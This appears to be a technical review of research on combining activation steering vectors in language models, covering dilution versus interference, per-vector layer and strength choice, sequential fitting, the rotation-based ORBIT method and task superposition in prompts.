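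Dilution predicts rising coherence, because under this method the total push gets smaller with each added vector. If each vector had instead added its own disturbance, the text should have become less coherent. On Llama, the mean of four unit vectors at layer 20 has a length of about 4, roughly 11% of the stream length that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured one layer earlier. Subbiah and colleagues similarly conclude that α probably needs to increase with the number of styles.

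How much it should increase depends on what the researcher wants to hold constant. Besides the sum and the mean, a third rule is to add the vectors and rescale the result to a fixed length. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses this rule to steer towards several concepts in a model with concept vectors built into its architecture. The table compares the rules for four perpendicular unit vectors, with a coefficient of 1.

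| Rule | Push along each vector | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 2 |
| Sum rescaled to length 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.5 |

None of these rules keeps both the push per style and the total length constant. To give each of four styles on Qwen the same push of 29 that it gets in a pair, α would need to double from 58 to 116, and the total length would rise from 41 to 58. The text might remain coherent at that strength, since 58 is twice the length of an average style vector, but this is untested.

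Steering can have an effect even when the resulting PLUME score is zero, because zero is the middle of a scale from -2 to 2. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that giving a model a user's true preferences in words raised the score by 3.17 points for one type of task and 2.91 for the other. Since no score can exceed 2, the models without preferences must have averaged about -0.9 or lower. If the same holds for Qwen and Llama, a steered score of zero is a clear improvement over no steering.

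The same figures show that the styles can coexist in one text. The lowest possible score is -2, so the models that knew the preferences must have averaged at least 0.9. Those tests used prompts and possibly more capable models, but contradictions between the requested styles are still unlikely to be the main reason the steered models failed.

An older experiment had failures that dilution can't explain. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) combined vectors for five behaviours into one vector on Llama 2 7B Chat. They tried sums and means, with and without tuned coefficients, and injected the results with a positive or negative sign. Most effects shrank, and only the effect on short-sighted choices remained substantial and in the intended direction. Some of this shrinkage is unavoidable when five vectors are averaged.

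But the behaviour "anti-immigration" generally moved the wrong way, with its score falling when the combined vector was added and rising when it was subtracted, although the behaviour's own vector had worked normally. A weaker push in the right direction should shrink the effect, not reverse it. The other four vectors may have partly opposed this one and together outweighed it. Van der Weij and colleagues had more success when they injected each vector at a different layer.

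### An experiment to separate dilution from interference

The experiments lack a comparison with a single vector applied at exactly the strength it has inside the combination. Five runs would be enough to test this for two nearly perpendicular styles, A and B, on Qwen at layer 20, with the judge scoring style A on the same questions in every run.

| Run | Push along A | Other push | Total length |
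|---|---|---|---|
| A at full strength | 58 | None | 58 |
| A at half strength | 29 | None | 29 |
| A with a random perpendicular vector | 29 | 29 | 41 |
| A with B | 29 | 29 | 41 |
| B alone | 0 | 29 | 29 |

The difference between the first two runs is the effect of dilution. The run with the random vector measures how much adding any vector of that size weakens style A, regardless of direction. If A scores lower with B than with the random vector, B's direction is the cause.

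Part of that last difference could still be a simple side effect of B, which is why the fifth run is necessary. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* has an example of how such a side effect can be mistaken for interference. Subtracting a sycophancy vector alone lowered warmth from 61.5 to 26.5, and adding a warmth vector alone raised it from 61.5 to 66.0. Doing both gave 30.0, which the paper describes as interference. But adding the separate changes of -35 and +4.5 to the baseline gives 31, so the effects were almost additive. Warmth was low because subtracting the sycophancy vector lowers it even when no warmth vector is added.

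Suppose that style A scores 76 at full strength, 58 at half strength, 57 with the random vector and 56 with B. Dilution would then explain 18 of the 20 points lost when A is combined with B. If A instead scored 74 at half strength and 56 with B, and neither the random vector nor B alone had much effect on A's score, interference would explain most of the loss.

The experiment needs many random vectors and a careful measure of text quality. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran a similar control with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into more interpretable directions. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, suppressing any one of three features left recipes and instructions intact. Suppressing all three at the same coefficient filled 7 of 72 texts with placeholder words. Random vectors that distorted the residual stream by the same amount did so in only 6 of 2,400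 texts, so the combined damage depended on the direction of the change as well as its size.

However, the random vectors reduced the variety of words in the text by about a third. The usual checks for repetition and length can miss such damage. In some settings, they detected no degeneration even though variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. A study of styles should therefore measure variety of vocabulary as well as the judge's coherence score.

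It should also repeat the runs at several strengths, since different vectors have their strongest effect at different strengths. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* finds each vector's usable range before combining it with others. One power-seeking vector worked only at coefficients between about -0.6 and 0.5, and its effect declined outside that range. Halving such a vector's coefficient from 1 to 0.5 could strengthen the trait, and a comparison at a single strength would miss the effect of dilution.

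## Choosing a separate layer and strength for each vector

Output language and brevity should be easier to combine than two writing styles, because an answer can be short in any language. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector for each and injected the two at different layers in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They conclude that vectors add reliably if each one has a suitable layer and strength. On average, though, the language and brevity vectors together did worse than a prompt asking for a brief answer in the target language.

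### Injection at one layer and at several in 2024

Van der Weij and colleagues first merged five behaviour vectors, with little success, and then injected each at a separate layer, from 11 to 15. With separate injection, short-sighted choices and wealth-seeking changed about as much as they had with single vectors. The effects on agreeableness and anti-immigration views were smaller and less stable. The fifth vector, for political sycophancy, had little effect even when used alone. Kang and colleagues set out to explain why earlier attempts to combine vectors had disagreed.

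*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) had more success adding vectors, which it learned by optimisation. Sums of two vectors steered Llama-2-7b-chat towards both behaviours. The two experiments differ in both the number of vectors and how the researchers obtained them, so either difference could explain the different results.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, searched for the best layer for each instruction and steered format and length together. For format, they also let the strength k depend on the current activation x:

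k = z̄ − x·u

Here u is a unit vector in the instruction's direction, and z̄ is the activation's average component along u when the prompt contains the instruction. Steering adds only enough of u to bring the component to z̄, so k shrinks if another vector has already pushed the activation along u. A fixed coefficient can't adjust in this way.

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, added vectors at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The best strength depended on the property. Language steering still worked well at high strengths, while even weak steering for formality could make the text less fluent. The vector also had to act throughout the reply. When they applied an Italian vector only to the first token, the model began with "Due", the Italian for "two", but continued in English, producing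 "Due to the arid climate".

### Vectors for language and conciseness

Kang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (14 and 32 billion). Three of these four models are larger than those in most steering experiments. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt. For each of nine languages, they subtracted the average activation over 260 English texts from the average over 260 texts in that language. For the conciseness vector, they compared 540 prompts with and without a request such as "Be concise". They rescaled every vector to length 1.

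The language vector comes from the language of the prompt but is meant to change the language of the reply. Chat models usually answer in the user's language, so the vector may work by making an English prompt resemble one in another language, such as German.

For each attribute and model, the researchers tried four layers and five strengths, from 1 to 8 on Llama and from 10 to 80 on Qwen. They used these settings for the combination:

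| Model | Language: layer, strength | Conciseness: layer, strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6, 4 | 14, 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16, 4 | 36, 8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10, 40 | 22, 60 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12, 80 | 28, 80 |

Language steering acts about a fifth of the way through each model and conciseness steering just under halfway. These are the best or nearly the best of the four layers. On the larger Qwen model, for instance, conciseness steering did slightly better at layer 44, but the researchers kept each vector's relative depth the same for all models. Three of the eight strengths are the highest they tried, so stronger steering might have worked better. The researchers chose all the strengths from runs with one vector and did not adjust them for using the two together.

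### How the study measures joint success

Three measures go into the score for language with conciseness:

- **Language (L)** is the share of replies that a language classifier assigns to the target language with more than 95% confidence.
- **Conciseness (C)** is the reduction in length, 1 − (steered tokens / baseline tokens), with a minimum of 0.
- **Relevance (R)** is a judge model's rating of whether the reply is a coherent answer to the question, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

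The study averages each measure over all replies and then takes the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/L + 1/C + 1/R)

A harmonic mean is low if any one measure is low, so a vector that produces perfect German but irrelevant replies still gets a low score. But each measure is averaged over all replies before the harmonic mean is taken, so the score can be moderately high even if no single reply has both attributes. If half the replies are in German at full length, the other half are in English but 90% shorter, and all are relevant, then L is 0.5, C is 0.45 and R is 1, which gives a score of 0.57. The share of replies that are both German and short would be a better test.

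The conciseness measure also depends on the language, because some languages use more tokens than English for the same content. If the baseline is a 200-token English reply, an English reply with half the content has 100 tokens and scores 0.5. In a language that uses 50% more tokens, the equivalent reply has 150 tokens and scores 0.25.

### Results against prompts

For each attribute, the prompted baseline adds the best of three phrasings of an instruction, as in "Answer in German. The answer should be brief." In Kang and colleagues' plots, the average score with both vectors generally fell below this baseline, and results varied considerably between languages on all four models. Qwen 14B did best, with high scores for most languages, and Llama 8B did worst. The token count may explain some of the variation between languages, but it can't easily explain why the vectors scored lower than prompting,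 since prompted replies receive the same penalty.

Each vector had worked on its own at a suitable layer and strength, but the joint score isn't directly comparable with the single-vector scores because it combines three measures instead of two. A fair test would compare one measure, such as the share of German replies, with and without the conciseness vector.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers gives numbers for a much larger set of combinations. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, paired nine languages with fourteen behaviours on nine models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. They injected every vector at every layer and compared fixed strengths with "gates", which calculate the strength at each layer from the current activation h:

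strength = w·h + b

The vectors stay fixed, and training adjusts only w and b. The average joint scores, out of 100, were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Fixed strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately for each vector | 64.8 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Gates trained together for each pair | 82.5 |

Fixed strengths scored 70.6 when the target language was English but 26.5 when it was Arabic. Gurgurov and colleagues call the earlier study's addition method "not reliable across settings", which summarizes the conciseness results more fairly than the original conclusion does.

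Training the gates together added almost 18 points with the same vectors, so strengths that suit each vector alone can be wrong for the pair. However, the vectors may not have kept their separate effects. On Llama 8B, the two gates had the same sign 71% of the time when trained separately but only 39% when trained together, so the jointly trained gates often added one vector while subtracting the other. They also learned from example texts that had both attributes, which makes the method closer to fine-tuning than to plain addition.

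### Why depth might matter

The layer where researchers can most easily read an attribute can differ from the layer where adding a vector changes behaviour. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) extracted vectors from demonstrations of twelve tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The vectors steered best at layers 2 to 8, but the correct answer became readable only at layers 28 to 32 with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the lens didn't reveal the answer at any layer. An early vector may act as an instruction, with enough layers remaining to carry it out.

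Conversely, according to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a layer can contain a concept in a nonlinear form that a difference of means doesn't capture. Steering there then fails even though the information is present.

The language vectors in Kang and colleagues' study show a similar mismatch. The difference between the average activations for English and for another language grows sharply with depth, yet steering at the latest layer they tried scored close to zero on every model. At that point, the model may have too few layers left to switch languages. But the study used the same strengths at every layer, as Feng and colleagues' layer test did, so steering at the latest layer may have been too weak.

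Using two layers changes how the vectors interact. On Llama 8B, the language vector u enters at layer 6 with strength a, and the conciseness vector v enters at layer 14 with strength b. If f stands for the layers in between, the activation after the second injection is

f(h + a·u) + b·v

The language vector reaches layer 14 as the shift f(h + a·u) − f(h), which may point in a different direction from u. The conciseness vector is therefore added to activations unlike the ones it was derived from, while the language vector passes through the first eight layers undisturbed. Van der Weij and colleagues expected such interactions to weaken steering, but in their experiment, using separate layers worked better than merging the vectors.

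Kang and colleagues never injected the language and conciseness vectors at the same layer, so their study can't show whether separating them helped. *SYNC* makes a more direct comparison for sets of three or four undesirable traits, measuring how steeply each trait's score rises with the coefficient. Fixed separate layers beat an averaged vector in 11 of 14 cases on Llama 3.1 8B but in only 6 of 14 on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Even the Llama result may be partly due to averaging, which dilutes each vector.

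*SYNC* chooses a new layer for each trait at every token, and it had the highest score in 21 of the 28 cases. Most of its gain came from steering the prompt tokens at every layer before the reply began. Changing layers during the reply produced a statistically significant improvement in only one of four settings. However, *First-Order Steering* (2026) found that the benefit of steering at all layers depends on the model.

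### Does near-orthogonality cause success?

Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may need to be nearly perpendicular to combine well. The cosine similarity between the language and conciseness vectors was close to zero at most depths but slightly positive in the later layers. They also paired language with a safety-related attribute whose vector was closer to perpendicular to the language vector, and on all four models that pair beat prompting on average. Within pairs, the languages that lost most when the vectors were combined tended to have cosine similarities further from zero, though they call this evidence preliminary.

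The explanation doesn't fit well with where the vectors are injected. The language and conciseness vectors overlap in the later layers, but both are injected in the first half of the model, where they are almost perpendicular. The overlap could matter only if the later layers turn the injected vectors into the overlapping directions, which the study doesn't test.

The way the model splits a language into tokens could also produce the correlation between overlap and poor conciseness scores, without any interference. Kang and colleagues note that the overlap with conciseness is larger for languages that need more tokens. Those languages also get lower conciseness scores for the same content.

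Near-orthogonality is not enough to make fixed strengths work well. The vectors in the follow-up had low cosine similarities too, yet fixed strengths averaged only 49.6. Nadaf found that cosine similarity was also a poor predictor of whether a vector extracted with one prompt wording works with another. It explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy than the task alone did.

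Whether two vectors combine well may depend more on the attributes themselves than on the angle between the vectors. An answer's language barely constrains its length, so one answer can easily meet both targets, and unrelated attributes may also tend to have perpendicular vectors. Separating the two explanations would require testing many pairs, including related attributes with perpendicular vectors and unrelated attributes with overlapping ones. If success tracks the angle for both related and unrelated attributes, geometry is the likelier cause.

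### Why separate layers worked less well for writing styles

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, pairs of style vectors at different layers often made the text incoherent. Part of the contrast with the language study by Kang and colleagues may come from different measures. The style study scored coherence separately, whereas Kang and colleagues included it in a three-point rating of relevance. One of their examples of successful steering is a short German answer about vaccination that has two grammatical errors in the phrase "Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit" and omits herd immunity, which the question asked about. A stricter measure might have revealed more damage in the language study.

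The kind of attribute probably matters too. Once a reply has started in German, the earlier words make the model more likely to continue in German. Many styles instead require conflicting word choices and layouts, as a screenplay and a bulleted list would.

The layers were also much closer together in the style study, at most 4 layers apart compared with 8 to 20 in the language study. A small gap gives the model few layers to process the first vector before the second is added.

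Neither study tuned the strengths for the combination. The style study's coherence threshold of 75 left less room for a second vector to lower text quality than Kang and colleagues' rule, which chose the strength with the best harmonic mean of attribute score and text quality. Suppose a higher strength raises an attribute's score from 0.80 to 0.85 but lowers text quality from 0.90 to 0.75. The higher strength meets the style study's threshold, but Kang and colleagues' rule would favor the lower one because the harmonic mean falls from 0.85 to 0.80.

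The number of vectors matters for larger combinations, although it can't explain the difference between pairs. Kang and colleagues saw more variation between languages with three vectors than with either pair. Gurgurov and colleagues measured the effect on general knowledge in two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one vector at a fixed strength, 41.6% with two and 39.2% with three. Guessing would give about 31%, so accuracy with two vectors was already too close to chance to fall much further with a third. With jointly trained gates, accuracy was 63.9% for two vectors and 61.2% for three, so most of the damage came from the fixed strengths rather than the number of vectors.

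## Fitting vectors in sequence and rotating instead of adding

Two methods from 2026 are based on the idea that simply adding vectors fails when there are several traits. Sequential Adaptive Steering fits each vector while the earlier ones are already steering the model, and ORBIT rotates activations towards the traits. Both methods beat a form of addition in their own tests, but neither set of tests shows that they did better mainly because they removed interference between traits. Kang and colleagues argue that addition does work for several traits if the vectors have a suitable layer and strength.

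### Fitting a vector to an already steered model

Florian Hoppe and three co-authors introduced Sequential Adaptive Steering in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*. They argue that an early vector changes the activations that reach later layers, so a vector fitted to ordinary activations may no longer point towards its trait there. Their procedure has five steps:

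1. They choose a middle layer for each trait, using short sentences that show a high or low level of it. The best layer has the largest gap between the two groups' average activations, relative to the spread within each group.
2. For the first trait, the model reads about 10,000 texts from BIG5-CHAT. A logistic regression learns to separate the activations of the "high" and "low" texts, and its weights, rescaled to length 1, become the steering vector.
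3. For the second trait, the model reads that trait's texts both without steering and with the first vector added at random strengths. The second regression learns from the mixture.
4. Each later regression learns from activations that all the earlier vectors have shifted.
5. They set a usable range of coefficients for each trait. The upper limit must keep the rise in perplexity below 50% and the fall in an F1 quality score below 25%. (Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so a higher value usually means less fluent text.)

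The paper calls this orthogonalisation, although no step makes the vectors exactly perpendicular. The random strengths indirectly bring them closer to perpendicular. Suppose the first vector shifts activations at the second trait's layer along a unit vector u. Because the strengths are random, the size of that shift is unrelated to whether a text is "high" or "low" on the second trait, so the regression predicts better if it gives less weight to u.

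In a simplified case, activations vary equally in all directions with variance σ², and the random shifts add variance s² along u. A standard linear classifier then changes from its original direction d to

d − [s² / (σ² + s²)]·(d·u)·u

This is a partial version of Gram–Schmidt. It removes half of the overlap with u when s equals σ, and 90% when s is three times σ. Unlike fixed orthogonalisation, it uses the shift as it appears at the later layer, after the intermediate layers have transformed it.

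However, it protects only the first trait. The second vector no longer pushes along u, but the first vector still does, and u may overlap with the second trait's original direction. Raising the first trait can therefore still change the second.

Order should matter too, because the first vector is unchanged while each later one loses whatever it shares with the vectors before it. Hoppe and colleagues don't compare different orders. The layers also limit the possible orders, since a vector added at layer 20 can't change activations at layer 15.

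### A personality with three target traits

The main test steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. The model wrote a short self-description in response to each of the 44 Big Five Inventory statements, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
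| Sequential fitting | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Separate fitting | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential fitting, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Sequential fitting moved the three traits by a total of 3.30 points in the intended directions, compared with 0.73 for separate fitting. It also damaged fluency less, raising perplexity by 46% instead of 173%. Accuracy on two standard tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, stayed the same with sequential fitting and fell by only one or two percentage points with separate fitting.

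The separately fitted vectors act at different layers, so this is not a comparison with a plain sum at one layer. Tuning may also have favoured sequential fitting, which stayed just inside the limits on perplexity and F1. Separate fitting was far outside both limits, so its strengths did not suit the combination. Tuning probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because sequential fitting also reached higher trait scores at any given perplexity in a further comparison across strengths.

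The choice of layer mattered at least as much. With random layers, the three changes totaled only 0.01 points in the intended directions, at almost the same perplexity as before. So sequential fitting is not enough by itself, though how often it would fail is unknown because only one set of random layers was tested.

Hoppe and colleagues blame interference between vectors for the poor result of separate fitting, and cite *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* for the resulting collapse. But that study steered one trait at a time, and its trait directions were nearly perpendicular. It found that a single vector at a strength above 0.4 could turn the text into gibberish, which is evidence of oversteering rather than interference.

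The target personality is also a fairly easy test of interference. The paper's main example of overlapping vectors is extraversion and openness, but openness was not one of the three targets. Low agreeableness and high neuroticism probably reinforce each other, since earlier BIG5-CHAT directions for the two traits partly opposed each other.

To test whether the benefit comes from avoiding the earlier vectors, researchers could fit the later vectors under random shifts of the same size in unrelated directions. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from a more robust classifier. They would also need to score each vector alone at the strength it has in the combination, as the level test requires.

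### When the longest vector dominates the sum

*ORBIT*, by Narges Ghasemi and colleagues, begins with a different problem, the unequal lengths of trait vectors. On Llama-3.2-3B, the ratio between the longest and the shortest vector was 2.8 at layer 7. It fell to 1.4 by layer 14 and was 1.6 at layer 21. The trait with the longest vector can vary by layer, so moving the injection to another layer can change which trait dominates the sum.

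If two perpendicular vectors have lengths 10 and 2, their sum has length √(10² + 2²), or about 10.2. Its cosine similarity is 10/10.2 = 0.98 with the first vector and 2/10.2 = 0.20 with the second. The table shows the result for two vectors of equal length, and the strength of each push when the total length can't exceed 5.

| | Lengths 10 and 2 | Equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the first vector | 0.98 | 0.71 |
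| Cosine similarity with the second vector | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Push along the first, total length 5 | 4.90 | 3.54 |
| Push along the second, total length 5 | 0.98 | 3.54 |

Before any limit applies, the sum has a component of 2 along the second vector, the same as that vector has alone, so the long vector doesn't interfere with the short one. But when a researcher scales the whole sum with one coefficient and has to keep that coefficient low to preserve coherence, the long vector accounts for most of the available strength.

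Equalising the lengths solves this without rotation, but it doesn't guarantee equal effects on behaviour. Some traits need a stronger push than others, and averages of unit vectors still lost much of the expression of individual writing styles. Equal lengths also don't help when two vectors point in opposite directions. The example is more extreme than the measured cases, since a ratio of 2.8 would give cosine similarities of 0.94 and 0.34.

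### Rotation in a plane

ORBIT extends a method for single traits. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations within a plane. One axis of the plane, x, points along the trait direction, and the other, y, is perpendicular to it. Rotation by an angle θ gives the new coordinates

x′ = x·cos θ − y·sin θ

y′ = x·sin θ + y·cos θ

Squaring x′ and y′ and adding them gives x′² + y′² = x² + y², so the length within the plane stays the same. The rest of the activation is perpendicular to the plane and doesn't change, so the total length stays the same too.

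Suppose an activation has x = −3 along the trait axis and y = 4 along the other axis of the rotation plane, with a part of length 12 outside the plane, for a total length of 13. Rotating the in-plane part fully onto the trait axis gives x = 5 and y = 0 and keeps the total length at 13. Adding 8 along the trait axis also gives x = 5, but leaves y at 4 and increases the total length to about 13.6.

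Vu and Nguyen favour rotation because current models rescale activations before each attention and feed-forward block, which makes direction more important than length. Activations also tend to grow with depth, so adding a vector with a fixed coefficient turns them less in later layers, while the effect of a fixed rotation angle on their direction doesn't depend on their length.

Rotation may not owe its usefulness to keeping the activations' length constant. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, steered seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters towards single concepts such as positive sentiment. Restoring the original length after an addition made little difference, and with strong steering, a fixed length could reduce fluency. Letting the rotated activations grow by 20% lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8,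 while the measures of the target behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

### How ORBIT combines several rotations

Rotating towards one trait and then another makes the result depend on the order. ORBIT instead makes a single rotation in a space that contains all the traits. It acts on the rescaled activations just before every attention and feed-forward block, which means 56 places in the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B. At each place, it works as follows:

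1. Each trait k gets two perpendicular axes of length 1. The first, b_k, is the direction of the usual difference of means, and the second is the main remaining direction in which the paired differences vary.
2. ORBIT merges the axes of all K traits into one subspace with at most 2K dimensions.
3. For each new token, it measures how far the activation h opposes each trait: g_k = max(0, −h·b_k). A trait that h already points towards gets a value of zero.
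4. It adds the first axes with these weights, r = Σ g_k·b_k, and rescales r to length 1 to get the target direction t. If every weight is zero, it leaves the activation alone.
5. It splits h into a part inside the subspace, h_in, and a part outside it, h_out. It then turns the inside part to point along t without changing its length: h′ = ‖h_in‖·t + h_out.
6. An optional "boost" adds β·Σ g_k·v_k, where v_k is the difference of means at its original length and β is a tuned strength.

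The paper defines the boost slightly differently, as the projection of v_k onto the plane of the trait's two axes. But v_k already lies in that plane, so the projection doesn't change it. The boost is therefore a weighted sum of ordinary trait vectors, and differences in the lengths of those vectors can affect it.

The rotation doesn't remove conflicts between traits either. Suppose the first axes of two traits have a cosine similarity of −0.45, as those of "concise" and "expert" do at one layer, and the activation has components of −3 and −1 along them. If we ignore the second axes, the weights are 3 and 1, and the rotation changes the components to about 3.8 and −0.5. The activation now points strongly toward the first trait but still slightly away from the second.

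The printed algorithm can also weaken a trait that doesn't need adjusting. If two perpendicular traits have components of −3 and 4, only the first gets a weight above zero, and the rotation changes the components to 5 and 0. The paper's overview mentions that the subspace may shrink to one trait's plane, which would preserve the 4, but the algorithm doesn't include this step.

### Results with one, two and three traits

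Ghasemi and colleagues built TraitFactory, a benchmark of 1,077 questions and 13 traits, to test tendencies deeper than tone. Their main experiments used five of the traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy), alone and in every combination of two or three. GPT-4o-mini scored each target trait from 0 to 10 and coherence from 0 to 100. They applied the plain sum of the trait vectors at one layer, at the highest strength that kept the text acceptably coherent.

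| Model | Traits | Unsteered score | Sum: score, coherence | ORBIT: score, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 1.43 | 2.69, 89.3 | 3.99, 89.7 |
| | 2 | 1.76 | 2.50, 88.0 | 4.03, 89.0 |
| | 3 | 1.92 | 2.33, 86.3 | 3.75, 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 1.29 | 2.89, 83.7 | 3.48, 88.8 |
| | 2 | 1.66 | 1.69, 83.9 | 3.44, 89.6 |
| | 3 | 1.79 | 1.84, 86.2 | 3.18, 88.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1.40 | 2.20, 89.4 | 2.91, 90.2 |
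| | 2 | 1.69 | 2.27, 87.8 | 3.36, 89.7 |
| | 3 | 1.86 | 2.21, 89.3 | 3.83, 88.4 |

ORBIT scored higher than the sum in all nine rows, usually with more coherent text. The scores are still low, however, because most of the scale lies above the average of about 4.

The unsteered scores rise as the number of target traits goes from one to three, perhaps because the judge scores all the target traits in one request. They should stay about the same, because each trait appears equally often in sets of each size. It is therefore safer to compare methods at the same number of traits than across different numbers.

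Averaged over the three models, ORBIT's lead over the sum was 0.87 points with one trait and 1.46 with either two or three. Since a single vector has no other vector to interfere with or dominate it, more than half of the lead with several traits may be unrelated to combining vectors.

Ghasemi and colleagues also tested five conversational tones from an existing benchmark, ToneBank. ORBIT's average lead was 0.28 points with one tone, 0.36 with two and 0.06 with three, and with three tones the sum did slightly better on two of the models. On Llama-3.1-8B, ORBIT led by 0.52 points with four tones and 0.32 with five, but its coherence with five was 81.6, compared with 87.2 for the sum.

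Controlling scale seems to explain ORBIT's gains better than resolving conflicts between directions does. Resolving conflicts should help most where vectors oppose one another, but ORBIT helped more on TraitFactory, whose vectors mostly have small cosine similarities, than on the tones, which include clearly opposed pairs. The trait vectors also differ more in length than the tone vectors. This evidence is indirect, since the sum may have left more room for improvement on traits such as deception, which safety training suppresses.

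### Separating rotation from the boost

An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B measures how much the rotation contributes. Over all pairs of the five traits, the average score was 2.13 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with rotation and a standard boost. Rotation accounts for 0.30 of the 1.38 points gained, and the boost, which adds vectors, accounts for the rest. Doubling the boost raised the score to 4.12 but lowered coherence from 82.2 to 56.6.

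Rotation alone also had small effects on Llama-3-8B in a test where the goal was helpful, coherent and concise answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, verbosity fell from 2.71 to 2.50, while helpfulness and coherence rose by less than 0.1.

The plain sum never scored above 2.16 in the Qwen ablation, at any strength. The boost is also a sum of trait vectors, so its success can't come from avoiding addition. It differs from the plain sum by acting throughout the model and by being strongest on tokens that oppose a trait. Applying the boost at the same places without the rotation would show whether these differences are enough, but the published ablations don't include that run.

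Another ablation compares ORBIT with simpler ways of combining rotations. For empathy and sycophancy on Llama-3.2-3B, the unsteered scores were 6.75 and 1.94. Averaging two separate rotations raised them to 7.25 and 2.00, while ORBIT raised them to 8.75 and 3.44. The paper attributes ORBIT's larger gains to the shared subspace, but it doesn't specify whether this ORBIT run included the boost, which the simpler methods lacked. The scores are all multiples of 1/16, so each is probably an average of about 16 answers. For "concise" and "expert", ORBIT's average lead over the best simpler method was only 0.12 points.

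Extra tuning probably doesn't explain ORBIT's lead over the sum. The researchers tuned one strength per combination for both methods, and they also tuned the layer for the sum. Much of ORBIT's advantage may come from adjusting its strength to each token, much as a gate does.

Gurgurov and colleagues independently tested ORBIT on pairs of a behaviour and a language. Its average joint score ranged from 27.1 out of 100 on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 53.2 on the 14-billion-parameter one. On Llama-3.1-8B it averaged 48.7, but scores varied widely by target language, from 19.5 for the hardest to 79.3 for the easiest.

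## Mixed demonstrations and the limits of a single task vector

The methods described so far add vectors to a model from outside. A prompt can also mix tasks by including demonstrations of more than one, and the model then forms its own activation from the mixture. With such prompts, language models often give substantial probability to the right answers for several tasks at once. This resembles additive composition, but the answer the model writes follows only one task. A single task vector also fails on some mixtures that the same model handles well when the demonstrations are in the prompt.

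### Several tasks in one prompt

Xiong, Cai and colleagues call this ability task superposition in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024). In one test, the prompt contained 80 sums in random order. Twenty had answers in digits, twenty in English words, twenty in French and twenty in Spanish. The query was "91 + 83 →". Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11, which left 0.02 for everything else.

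The researchers tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on four sets of tasks, with 100 prompts for each set. In every set, each model gave at least two tasks a non-negligible median probability. The models rarely divided probability evenly between the tasks, although each task had the same number of demonstrations. For example, Qwen favoured sums in English words, and GPT-3.5 strongly favoured naming a country's capital over naming its continent or writing the country's name in upper case.

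Xiong and colleagues describe the output as a weighted sum over tasks:

P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) · P(task | prompt)

The last factor is the probability the model implicitly gives to each task. They call this account an over-simplification, but it fits a small model that they trained from scratch. Every training prompt demonstrated a single task, such as retrieving the second character of a string. When they gave the model a prompt with equal numbers of demonstrations of two tasks, it gave each task's answer a probability of about 0.5. Superposition therefore doesn't require mixed prompts in training. Among Qwen-1.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones generally gave probabilities closer to each task's share of the demonstrations.

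Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, suggest how a mixture could form inside the model, although their prompts demonstrate one task at a time. Working mainly on the small open model gemma-2-2b, they blocked the final token's attention to all but one demonstration and the query, and recorded the resulting function vector. They repeated this for each demonstration and fitted the vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

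v ≈ w1·v1 + w2·v2 + … + wn·vn

The fitted sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector. Injecting it into prompts without demonstrations recovered most of the real vector's effect on accuracy. Part of this result follows from the architecture, since an attention head outputs a weighted sum over token positions. The more informative finding is that a single set of weights, with one fixed weight per position, fitted a whole batch of prompts.

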